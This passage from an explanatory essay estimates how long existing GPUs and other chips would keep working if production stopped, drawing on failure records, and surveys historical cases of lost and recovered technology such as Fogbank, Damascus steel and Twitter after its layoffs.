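- n is a number that engineers find by testing, usually between 1 and 2.
- Eₐ is the activation energy, the energy an atom needs to break loose, in electronvolts (eV).
- k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin.
- T is the temperature in kelvins, which is the Celsius temperature plus 273.15.

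Suppose Eₐ is 0.7 eV and an operator cools a chip from 105°C to 85°C without changing the current. A and J cancel out, and the ratio of the new life to the old one is:

e^[(0.7 ÷ 0.00008617) × (1/358.15 − 1/378.15)] = e^1.20 ≈ 3.3

Wires that would have lasted 10 years now last about 33. If the operator also runs the chip more slowly, so that the current density falls by 20 per cent, and n is 2, their life is multiplied by a further 1/0.8², or about 1.6. Operators could therefore lengthen their reserve time after production ended, but each chip would do less work in a given time.

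Failure records from working machines are a better guide to lifespan than Black's equation, which covers only one way for a computer to fail. The insulation inside transistors also breaks down, and fans and power supplies wear out. Joints crack as they heat up and cool down, so switching a machine off every night to spare its wires could do more harm than good. Designers also limit the current in newer chips to reach a target lifetime, so thinner wires do not necessarily shorten a chip's life.

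### Interruptions and dead chips

Most published records count interruptions rather than dead chips. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a training job at Meta that used about 32,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. The job was interrupted 2.3 times per 1,000 servers per day, or about 0.84 times per server per year. Many servers needed only a reboot, and some of the interruptions came from software bugs or network cables. If each interruption had instead destroyed a randomly chosen server, Meta would have lost more than half of the servers within a year.

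The faults that took the most skill to find were wrong calculations. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by such errors to seven servers, after investigations that lasted from several hours to several days. If no replacements were available, operators would be tempted to keep using such servers.

Records from smaller systems show that an error rarely means a lost chip. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 new Nvidia B200 GPUs. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes an 800-GPU system in its first three months of full operation. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. For *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) bought 128 retired Nvidia V100 GPUs, a model first sold in the late 2010s, and ran them for a year.

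| System | Recorded trouble | What became of the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Lablup, 504 GPUs, 55 days | 17 failures | For 10 of them, the prescribed remedy was a restart or reset |
| *SAKURAONE*, 800 GPUs, 3 months | 21 faults | Restarts cleared most of them within minutes |
| Delta (Cui and colleagues), 848 GPUs, 855 days | 63,253 errors | Staff probably replaced about six GPUs after serious memory errors |
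| Cao and colleagues, 128 used GPUs, 1 year | 58 incidents | Resets cleared 50, and 8 parts needed replacing, including 1 GPU |

On Delta, a single faulty GPU produced 99 per cent of the most common type of error, so a raw error count is a poor guide to the number of broken chips. Cao and colleagues lost one GPU in 128, a rate of 0.8 per cent a year, but with so few failures the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4 per cent. They had stress-tested the chips and rejected weak ones before they started, which lowers the figure, but the chips had already spent years in a data centre, which may have raised it.

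Many repairs have nothing to do with chips. In a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs, software faults accounted for 46 per cent of maintenance tickets, hardware for 41 per cent, and the building and its surroundings for 13 per cent (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*).

Some operators report much higher failure rates. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of 2 to 5 per cent of hardware failing each month, with many of the failures needing repair by the manufacturer. At 5 per cent a month, almost half the hardware would fail at some point in a year. Most of IBM's failed hardware presumably returned to service, but the manufacturer had spare parts and trained technicians, and both would run short after production ended. Waiting for technicians can already be the main delay in repairs. In *SIGMA* (2025), repair time depended mainly on when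 an outside company could service a machine's AI chips.

*HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI model that identifies faults in Google's data centres cut the downtime of its GPU machines by 18.3 per cent. The model would help people keep ageing chips running, provided they reserved some of the surviving chips to run it.

### How long a GPU lasts

Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, disputes the popular claim that data-centre GPUs last three years at most. He cites Google's claim to have eight-year-old AI chips in constant use, and a statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 GPUs, which went on sale in 2020. Both companies have an interest in making their equipment look durable, but they made these claims under their own names. Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life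 can be surprisingly short*, took the three-year figure from an investor's post that quoted an unnamed Google architect, and warned that he could not verify the source. Goedecke suspects that the quotation came from a paid interview in which the expert had a reason to sound certain.

The longest detailed record comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that held 18,688 GPUs. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) reports that Titan ran for nearly seven years and that its GPUs went through three rounds of rework in that time. *SSH-Net* (2026) reanalyses 19,319 of the GPUs that served in Titan and finds that 4,220 (22 per cent) failed at least once. That would be about 3.5 per cent a year if every GPU had served the full seven years, but many did not, so the true rate was higher.

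Titan's GPUs also failed sooner at the top of each cabinet than at the bottom. Goedecke explains that cold air came in from below, and that more than 95 per cent of the GPUs in the bottom section survived three years. Cooler chips last longer, as Black's equation predicts, although heat also speeds up kinds of failure that the equation does not cover.

Companies often replace working GPUs because newer ones do more with the same electricity, so some short lifetime figures are for how long a chip stays profitable, not how long it works. That limit would not apply if nobody could buy newer chips.

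### How fast the stock would shrink

Shilov also estimated that about 9 per cent of GPUs fail each year. He used data from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, where GPU faults caused 148 interruptions in 54 days and faults in the GPUs' memory caused another 72. Those 220 interruptions are equivalent to about 1,490 a year, which is 9 per cent of 16,384. The estimate treats every interruption as a lost GPU. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that staff had to intervene significantly only three times in those 54 days, which suggests that many of the chips recovered, though automatic systems can also swap out a dead machine.

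An annual failure rate of 9 per cent is a cautious but not absurd assumption for a world without spare parts. If a share r of the chips fails each year, the share still working after t years is (1 − r)ᵗ, and half remain after ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − r) years.

| Assumed loss per year | Share left after 10 years | Years until half are left |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 69 |
| 3% | 74% | 23 |
| 9% | 39% | 7.3 |
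| 20% | 11% | 3.1 |

The failure rate would not stay constant. It falls at first as weak parts fail early (faults on SAKURAONE fell from 13 in the first month to 3 in the third), and wear should raise it again later, so the longest times in the table are the least reliable.

If governments rationed the surviving chips, critical functions could continue well after half the fleet had failed. If those functions needed 5 per cent of today's capacity and 9 per cent of the remaining chips were lost each year, there would be enough chips for about 32 years. If the rate of loss doubled after the tenth year, there would be enough for about 20.

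A better estimate would need the rate at which operators physically replace hardware, which they rarely publish. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that Meta tracks this rate separately from training failures and unplanned downtime.

### Getting more out of old hardware

John Carmack, who programmed the graphics for the 1993 game *Doom*, replied to LaurieWired that "more of the world than many might imagine could run on outdated hardware". Today's programs waste much of a computer's power because computing is cheaper than programmers' time. Many are split into dozens of small services that send each other messages, and are written in languages that the computer has to translate as it runs them. Carmack would rebuild each as a single program translated in advance, and he expected companies to do this once computing became scarce and expensive. He accepted that innovative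 products would become much rarer.

Cao and colleagues' cluster is a fair test of this idea for AI. A V100 GPU has 16 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold a model with 70 billion weights. Cao's team wrote software that splits the model into layers and passes each result along a chain of up to 80 GPUs. Ordinary processors handle the transfers so that the GPUs don't sit idle. With this software, 128 GPUs that now cost about $60 each could run the model.

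The cluster of old chips was slow, however. It produced about 1,500 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 37,000 from eight new B200s, and used roughly 40 times as much electricity per token. Better software can keep a model available on old chips, but a country that relied on them would soon reach the limits of its power supply.

Rewriting the world's software would also take programmers who understand it, and comprehension debt would slow them down. This is a reason to start early, while enough chips remain to run the AI coding tools that could do much of the rewriting.

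### What a leading-edge chip requires

A chip factory builds circuits in layers on a disc of very pure silicon. For each layer, it coats the disc with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto it and etches the pattern into the material below. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, which a machine produces by firing a laser at tiny drops of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes these machines. It sold 44 of them in 2024, most for well over $150 million each. ASML depends on specialist suppliers such as Zeiss for the mirrors and Trumpf for the lasers.

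The factories are almost as concentrated. In *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that in 2022 Taiwan had 69 per cent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips, and South Korea had the rest. New factories elsewhere have begun to reduce that share. *Slowing Moore's Law* attributes the concentration to cost. A factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, and by 2017 estimates for the next one in Taiwan had reached $20 billion. Only a company that sells enormous numbers of chips can recover that cost, so small workshops could not simply take over if the large factories were lost.

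Supplies of purified materials have held up better than many people feared, although they also look fragile. Before 2022, Ukraine produced about half of the world's chip-grade neon, a gas used in the lasers of older lithography machines. Russia's invasion shut the country's two main producers, but chip factories kept running by using stocks, recycling gas and finding new suppliers. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene closed the mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, the main source of the very pure quartz in which manufacturers melt silicon. The mines reopened within weeks. Each disruption affected only one material, while the rest of the industry was intact and could pay for a workaround.

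Chip production would end altogether only if factories on several continents closed or were destroyed. Losing Taiwan alone would be a catastrophe for AI companies, but it would leave most of the world's capacity to make older chips intact.

### Moving the know-how

Surviving machines would be of little use without people who could run them. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that chipmaking depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that an AI which killed everyone would probably doom itself by losing the engineers who make its chips. A reader objected that this overstates the difficulty by overlooking obvious partial remedies. The objection also applies to human survivors, who could reopen a simpler factory first. But written instructions can be inadequate even when the original organisation is still in place, as American weapons engineers found when they had to rediscover how to make one of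 their own materials.

The Taiwanese company TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, has shown that such know-how can be transferred to another country. In May 2020 it announced a factory in Arizona, with production planned to start in 2024. In 2023 it postponed the start to 2025, saying too few local workers could install the specialised equipment, and sent technicians from Taiwan. It also trained hundreds of American engineers in Taiwan for a year or more. The New York Times reported in 2024 that about half of the plant's 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan. Volume production began at the end of that year, and a TSMC executive said the plant's share of working chips was about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan.

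TSMC's Arizona factory took about four and a half years to go from announcement to production. If 9 per cent of the remaining chips were lost each year, 65 per cent of existing chips would still be running after that time. But TSMC could buy new machines and train people in a working factory. If survivors could do neither, they would have to rebuild the machine makers first. ASML took roughly two decades to get from early research on extreme ultraviolet machines to mass production in about 2019. People repeating the work would know that it can succeed, and would have drawings, surviving machines and some of the original engineers. After 20 years, 15 per cent of the old chips would still be running if the 9 per cent rate held.

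Chip companies say they are already short of staff. *Chipping Away* (2023), by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Oxford Economics, projected that the American industry would add about 115,000 jobs by 2030 and have trouble filling 67,000 of them, including about 26,000 for technicians and 27,000 for engineers. Deloitte estimated in 2022 that the industry would need more than a million additional skilled workers worldwide by 2030. These forecasts suggest that few trained people would be free to staff a replacement industry if the existing one were destroyed. They are forecasts of growth, though, and not evidence that existing factories are losing the ability to make chips. The association also lobbies for training subsidies and easier visas, so it has an interest in predicting shortages.

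### Making older chips instead

Survivors would not have to start with the most advanced chips. Engineers label each generation by a length in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for more advanced processes. *Slowing Moore's Law* reproduces a 2012 count in which 20 manufacturers could make 130 nm chips, but only 5 could make chips at 22 and 20 nm, the most advanced sizes at the time. Lithography machines for 130 nm chips use ordinary ultraviolet lasers, and ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon all make them.

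One person can make a very simple chip. In 2021 Sam Zeloof made one with about 1,200 transistors in his parents' garage in New Jersey, roughly half as many as Intel's first microprocessor had in 1971. He used second-hand equipment and bought his silicon ready-made, so he still depended on the industry. His chip could not run a hospital, but it shows that people outside large companies know the basic method.

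Most critical functions could run on chips far simpler than today's. In 2000, Intel's best desktop processors were 180 nm chips, and power grids, waterworks, banks and hospitals used chips of that generation or older.

| Function | What 130–180 nm chips could do | What people would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Water and power | Run pump controllers, protective relays and control-room screens | Detailed forecasts and some remote monitoring |
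| Payments | Keep accounts, and run cash machines and card terminals | Instant checks by large fraud-detection models |
| Hospitals | Store text records and run monitors and many scanners | AI analysis of images and fast access to large files |
| Communications | Run telephone exchanges, email and simple web pages | Most video and today's smartphones |
| AI | Run very small models | Anything like today's chatbots and coding agents |

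A permanent return to chips like those of the late 1990s would end AI as people now know it, though such chips could still run water, power and payment systems. In 2024 the company EXO Labs ran a language model with one billion weights on a Pentium II, a processor from that period, and the model produced about one token every two minutes.

Switching to older kinds of chips would still be hard. Hospitals and banks no longer have the programs they used in 2000, and their present ones would not fit on computers built with such chips, so somebody would have to do the rewriting that Carmack describes. The factories that make older chips also contain computers, so they would have to start up while enough existing chips still worked to control their pumps, furnaces and lithography machines. That is less of a problem if existing chips last for decades, but a serious one if the survivors wait to start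 the factories until most chips have failed.

### Rebuilding the software tools

New chips need software, and software tools have a circular dependency of their own. A compiler translates a human-readable program into instructions a processor can carry out. Most compilers must themselves be compiled, often by an earlier version of the same compiler. If every working copy were lost, the compiler's readable text would be useless by itself. Ken Thompson pointed out a related danger in "Reflections on Trusting Trust" (1984), which is that somebody could hide malicious instructions in a compiler so that it inserts them into every later version, even though the text of those versions looks clean.

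Volunteers in a project called Bootstrappable Builds have largely solved this. They start with a program so small that a person can check every byte, and use it to build a slightly better tool, which builds the next. In "The Full-Source Bootstrap" (2023), Janneke Nieuwenhuizen and Ludovic Courtès announced that Guix, a free collection of software, could build more than 22,000 packages from a starting program of 357 bytes, shorter than this paragraph. The chain runs roughly like this:

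1. The starting program turns typed pairs of digits and letters into a file that the processor can run.
2. People use it to build an assembler, which accepts short written instructions instead of codes.
3. The assembler builds a simple compiler for a small part of the programming language C.
4. That compiler builds larger ones, up to GCC, a standard compiler that can build most free software.

The Guix version still needs a running operating system and a helper program of about 25 megabytes to carry out the steps. It also needs the source code of every tool involved, so people would have to keep offline copies.

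If chip production ended, the chain would probably be a backup, since compilers are files and millions of copies exist. Engineers could use one working computer to prepare programs for a newly made processor. They would need the chain if malicious software had spread so widely that nobody trusted the existing copies, or if the new processor were the only machine left. Chip factories have no equivalent, because so much of what their engineers know is tacit.

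## Historical cases of lost and recovered technology

If chip production ended, engineers would have to restart it without many of the people who knew how. Engineers in other fields have faced similar problems. Some lacked skilled people, and others lacked records, tools, materials or customers. What was missing in each case matters because hiring and training help only with a shortage of people.

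### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a nuclear warhead for submarine missiles. Outside experts think it is an aerogel, an extremely light solid full of gas. Workers at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it until 1989. The government then closed the production facility and dismantled everything except a small pilot plant.

In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 warhead and needed more Fogbank. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the agency had kept few records of how Fogbank was made and that almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left. Tools were also in short supply by then.

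The NNSA recognised the risk and planned to open a new factory in March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process. It also planned to practise at the pilot plant in the meantime and consider an easier substitute. The factory opened about a year late, partly because the agency and its contractor disagreed about safety rules. The pilot plant ran out of money in 2003, when other warheads took priority, and resumed work only in 2004. The agency also shelved the substitute, partly because it was confident that it could repeat its earlier work. It had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again" in its review of an earlier warhead programme.

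In March 2007 the agency found problems in the final batches. According to a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal, summarised in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, engineers had reconstructed the process from historical records but made a purer material than the original. The new purification step removed too much of an impurity that Fogbank needed to work, and that the original makers had never documented or controlled. Once the engineers understood this, they added the impurity in measured amounts.

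The first refurbished warhead was a year late, in September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million:

| Expense | Cost |
|---|---|
| Solving the Fogbank production problems | $22 million |
| Developing a substitute | $23 million |
| Keeping the warhead assembly plant and its technicians ready while they waited | $24 million |

Some popular accounts give a total of $92 million, apparently because they count the substitute twice. The $69 million was about 2 per cent of the W76 programme's estimated cost at the time. The Navy had to replace ageing parts in its old warheads and wait at least another year for new ones, but it still had warheads, so its reserve time covered the delay.

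In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA said that it had never forgotten the recipe, that retirements had only complicated the work, and that the new material was at least as good as the old. The agency had an obvious interest in saying so, but it may have been partly right, because its staff had never known that the impurity mattered and so could not have forgotten it. Former staff might have helped by repeating their old habits, including the ones that left the impurity in, but they could not have explained why those habits mattered.

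Management was also to blame. GAO noted that the factory opened a year late, which almost exactly matched the programme's delay, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that poor planning did at least as much harm as the lack of trained staff. Fogbank, often cited as proof that a country can forget its own technology, took about eight years to go from the decision to working production. Solving the unexpected problem took roughly one of those years.

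### Building a laser from published papers

The sociologist Harry Collins had described similar gaps in written knowledge decades earlier. For "The TEA Set" (1974), he interviewed scientists at British laboratories trying to build a new kind of carbon dioxide laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Papers about the laser were easy to get, but Collins found nobody who had made one work from written sources alone. Successful teams had all talked to people who had built one, and advice from someone who had only read about it was not enough.

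The laboratories kept some of the missing information secret because they were competing. But builders also left out details whose importance they had not noticed, such as how short one of the electrical connections had to be. A visitor who copied the layout would get the length right without knowing that it mattered. Collins later watched a physicist who had already built one of these lasers struggle to get a second one working.

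Collins described a longer delay in "Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire" (2001). Russian physicists had measured how long a sapphire crystal keeps ringing, and for about twenty years no Western group could match their result. A group in Glasgow succeeded in 1999, after long visits between the two teams. One trick was to put just enough grease on the thread that held the crystal, which a Russian visitor did by drawing the thread across his nose or behind his ear.

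The laser study leaves open whether documents alone could eventually be enough. The British teams could telephone someone who had succeeded, so none of them had to keep trying alone for years. The Canadians who built the first laser of this kind had no one to copy. Survivors with only the papers would be better off than those inventors, because they would know that the design works and have most of it in writing.

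### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied this reasoning to a whole technology. They argued that nuclear weapons designers rely on tacit knowledge as well as textbook physics. If the designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would in an "important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented, and anyone who wanted them back would partly have to reinvent them. This argument challenges the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented because the physics is in textbooks. MacKenzie (1996) reprints the argument in *Knowing Machines* and contrasts tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and therefore store and copy.

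Part of their evidence comes from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. They wrote in The Independent that the physicists expected making the plutonium or enriched uranium to be hard and turning it into a bomb to be easy. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought its task was too simple. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them solving engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

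They also looked at later nuclear weapons programmes. If written knowledge were enough, countries that had it should have built a bomb much faster than the Americans did. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a historical review in a CIA journal, covers several of these programmes. Each programme had help, but each delay could also be explained by something other than a lack of tacit knowledge.

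| Programme | Help it had | What happened | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Documents from Klaus Fuchs, a spy at Los Alamos | Four years to a copy of the American plutonium bomb, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project | It had to build a whole nuclear industry first |
| Britain | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs | Nearly six years from decision to test | It had less money and changed the design for safety |
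| Livermore, a second American laboratory | All of Los Alamos's written knowledge | Its first two tests failed | It was trying new designs and materials |
| Pakistan | Reportedly, Chinese blueprints and enough uranium for two bombs | Little apparent gain in speed | Secrecy and politics, and the reports may be wrong |

Livermore is probably the best evidence that tacit knowledge matters. Its staff had money, fissile material and access to secret documents, yet one of their devices was too weak to knock down the tower it was tested on. But they were trying a new design, which is harder than copying an old one, so even this case does not isolate the effect of tacit knowledge.

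The strongest evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument comes from an experiment at Livermore in the 1960s. According to Nautilus, the laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. By 1967 they had a plutonium design that experts thought would probably work. But they never had to build it. To find out how an explosive test would go, they described it on paper and the laboratory's specialists gave them the result. The experiment shows that newcomers can recover a design, but not how long they would take to machine the plutonium.

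A country can also preserve much of the skill without making new weapons. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. Three years later, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported fears at Los Alamos that within 10 or 20 years the country would be unable to maintain its weapons, and described an archive meant to prevent this. More than thirty years later, the country still maintains them. Gusterson (2005) describes how the laboratories tried to train new scientists with simulated tests and old data. The fears may have been exaggerated, or the archive and the training may have worked, but we can't tell which without knowing what would have happened if the laboratories had done nothing.

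According to Dennis, it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable weapons designer, and at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 such designers. If each works for 30 years after training, a country can maintain that number by training fewer than two new designers a year, which is much easier than starting again with none.

Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but probably does not stop it. He adds that people gradually build such knowledge into equipment. In the 1930s, a laboratory that wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, usually needed someone who had worked with its inventor. Companies now sell ready-made accelerators. Buying such equipment makes a technology easier to use but can hide how much the user depends on the supplier's skill.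 Chip factories depend in a similar way on the few companies that make their machines.

*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats reversibility as a matter of degree. A state that gives up its materials, expertise and institutions as well as its warheads would have more to rebuild, but Ritchie thinks that any state determined to do so regardless of time and cost probably could. "Uninvented" weapons would therefore take longer to restore but would not be permanently lost.

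### Technologies that people wrongly call lost

Damascus steel, the patterned metal of some old swords, is a better example of a lost technology than Roman concrete or the engines of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. Many lists of lost technologies include the concrete and the engines.

| Technology | What went missing | What survived | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
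| Roman concrete | Huge state building projects, experienced crews and much of the trade in volcanic ash | Buildings, and a written description by the architect Vitruvius | Engineers were again making mortar that sets under water in the 1750s |
| Damascus steel | The smiths' method and probably the right ore | Old blades | An American metallurgist and a bladesmith reproduced the pattern in the 1990s |
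| Saturn V engines | Suppliers, tooling and the workers' unwritten adjustments | Drawings on microfilm, production records and whole engines | NASA engineers rebuilt and fired one part in 2013 |

Modern builders can make much stronger concrete than the Romans did, but it was unclear why some Roman concrete had lasted so long. In "Hot Mixing" (2023), Linda Seymour, Admir Masic and colleagues argued that the Romans mixed in quicklime, which left small lumps of lime in the concrete. When water enters a crack, it dissolves some of the lime, which then hardens again and seals the gap. The team made concrete this way, and it sealed half-millimetre cracks within two weeks. Roman concrete also lasts because it has no steel bars inside to rust, and the surviving buildings make it seem more durable than it was, because others have collapsed.

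Damascus steel, like Fogbank, relied on impurities that its makers did not know were important. The metallurgist John Verhoeven and the bladesmith Alfred Pendray found that the steel's pattern depends on traces of metals such as vanadium, which smiths had no way to detect. If a mine ran out and the new ore lacked these metals, a smith could have followed his teacher's method perfectly and still failed to produce the pattern.

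NASA kept the Saturn V blueprints, despite a popular story that it threw them away. Rocketdyne, which made the engines, also wrote volumes of notes in case anyone wanted to restart production. When young NASA engineers took apart a stored F-1, the rocket's main engine, they found that workers had adjusted each engine by hand in ways the drawings didn't record. They scanned the parts, rebuilt the gas generator that drives the fuel pumps, and fired it successfully within about a year. Nobody has made a whole F-1 since, because nobody has ordered one. The United States can no longer build the F-1 quickly, but it can still send spacecraft beyond Earth's orbit, and in 2022 NASA sent one around the Moon using different engines.

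### Twitter after the layoffs

Twitter, now called X, is the best-known case of a large computer system that kept running after most of its staff left. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. He dismissed about half of its roughly 7,500 employees within days, and many others left after he demanded that they commit to long hours. In April 2023 he told the BBC that about 1,500 remained. The site kept running even under the extra traffic of the football World Cup in late 2022, although many observers, including former engineers, had expected it to collapse within weeks.

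Twitter became less reliable for a while. On 28 December 2022 many users could not log in for several hours. In February 2023 the site wrongly told people that they had reached their daily limit on posts. On 6 March links and images stopped working, and the newsletter Platformer reported that the company had put a single engineer in charge of the change that caused the failure. The New York Times, using figures from the monitoring group NetBlocks, counted at least four widespread outages in February 2023, compared with nine in all of 2022.

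Several of these failures followed changes to the system. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes how Musk decided to empty a data centre in Sacramento over Christmas 2022, against the advice of staff who wanted months to prepare. He had understood that the company's other data centres could take over. Musk said afterwards that nobody had told him the code contained about 70,000 references to Sacramento, and admitted the move had been a mistake. The company still had the code, but few of the remaining staff knew what assumptions were built into it.

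Twitter's case is good evidence against the idea that a complex system stops soon after its specialists leave. Its earlier engineers had automated much of its operation and built in spare capacity, which continued to help keep the service running. The case is weaker evidence about rebuilding. About 1,500 people stayed, including engineers who knew important parts of the system, and the company could hire from a large pool of experienced programmers. The engineers never had to restart the whole service from nothing or work without their usual tools. Twitter could also let some features get worse, because a social network can lose its images for an hour without putting lives at risk. A hospital or power grid has less room for such errors.

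### Rebuilding after a global catastrophe

Researchers who study recovery from global catastrophes consider much larger losses. In a 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez asked whether the collapse of civilisation would lead directly to human extinction. She considered catastrophes that killed 50, 90 and 99.99 per cent of people, the last leaving about 800,000 alive. She judged extinction within decades to be very unlikely in every case. One of her main reasons was that survivors could live on existing stocks of food and fuel while they learned to produce their own.

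How long that reserve lasts depends on how many people have died. If the world had enough stored food to feed everyone for four months and 99 per cent of people died, the food would in principle last the survivors 33 years, though most of it would spoil first. If AI systems stopped and food production stopped as a result, nearly everyone would be alive at the start and the food would last four months, but nearly all the specialists would be alive too. The food would therefore run out sooner than in Rodriguez's catastrophes, but restoration would probably take much less time.

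In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that even a catastrophe that killed 99 per cent of people would probably not prevent an eventual return to modern technology. Survivors would have libraries, tools, domesticated crops and the knowledge that industry is possible. He points to Hiroshima, where people restored some electricity and tram services within days of the atomic bomb, and to Europe, which did not lose its technology when the Black Death killed a large share of its population. His main worry is that people have already burned much of the easily reached coal that survivors might need to industrialise again.

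These examples support only part of the conclusion, because no industrial society has yet had to recover without outside help. Hiroshima received help from the rest of Japan, and the people who repaired power grids and computer systems also had outside help. Medieval Europeans mostly farmed and made things by hand, so each region could carry on without distant suppliers.

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research group that David Denkenberger co-founded, studies how people could survive a worldwide loss of electricity and industry. In "The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture" (2024), Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would fall if farmers could no longer get fuel, fertiliser and pesticides.

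| Period | Estimated fall in yield, depending on the crop |
|---|---|
| The first year, while farmers ration their remaining stocks | 15–37% |
| Later years, after the stocks run out | 35–48% |

Crop yields could fall by as much as 75 per cent in some regions, while most African countries would lose less because their farmers use fewer of these inputs. Losses on this scale could cause a severe famine without making farming impossible. The estimates come from a statistical model of how yields vary with inputs today, and nobody knows how accurate it would be if all the inputs vanished at once. ALLFED researchers propose preparing, for example, backup radio networks for sharing instructions when other communications fail.

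Feeding people without electricity takes far fewer specialists than making advanced chips. Farmers in many countries still work by hand or with animals, and could teach others. If a catastrophe killed 99 per cent of people at random, a maker of chip machinery with 40,000 employees would have about 400 left. They would be scattered among survivors who needed food first, and a world population of about 80 million might be too small to pay for a leading-edge factory. Rodriguez explicitly left aside whether technology might stagnate forever. Being confident that humanity would survive therefore doesn't justify confidence that it would recover advanced computing, although survivors would have centuries to try.

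### Which losses people remember

People choose these cases because they make good stories, and that distorts any estimate of how often technologies are lost. Suppose manufacturers stop making 1,000 products, and nobody wants 900 of them again. Engineers restart production of 95 of the others within a few months, but the last 5 take years. If newspapers write only about those 5, a reader might conclude that recovery is nearly always slow, although 95 per cent of the attempts took only a few months.

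Some recoveries in the same industry as Fogbank drew little attention. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made the plutonium cores of American warheads from 1952 until federal investigators raided it in 1989. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plant had documented its work throughout, but its records then went into a vault and were nearly forgotten. Los Alamos made its first approved core in 2007. The recovery was slow, partly because the government had not needed many new cores, but few people cite core production as a lost technology.

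Falling demand also makes losses look worse than they are. Nobody has built an F-1 rocket engine for decades, so an observer who counts only what factories make today would group it with technologies that people tried and failed to recover. The same problem complicates the debate over Tasmania's bone tools, which people may have stopped making because they no longer needed them.

Selection can also hide real losses. In 1901 divers recovered the Antikythera mechanism from a shipwreck about 2,000 years old. This Greek device used dozens of bronze gears to predict the positions of the Sun and Moon. Historians know of no machine of similar complexity from roughly the next thousand years. Without that one wreck, few people would have guessed that the skill had existed. Other techniques may have disappeared without leaving any object.

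A fairer sample would start with technologies that went out of production, chosen before anyone knew the outcome, and record what happened each time someone wanted one back. The American military may already have some of this data, because it flies aircraft for decades and tracks parts that manufacturers have stopped making. Its engineers usually buy a final stock, find a substitute or have another company make the part. Data on how long these replacements took, and which ones failed, would be more useful for estimating restoration time than another account of Fogbank.
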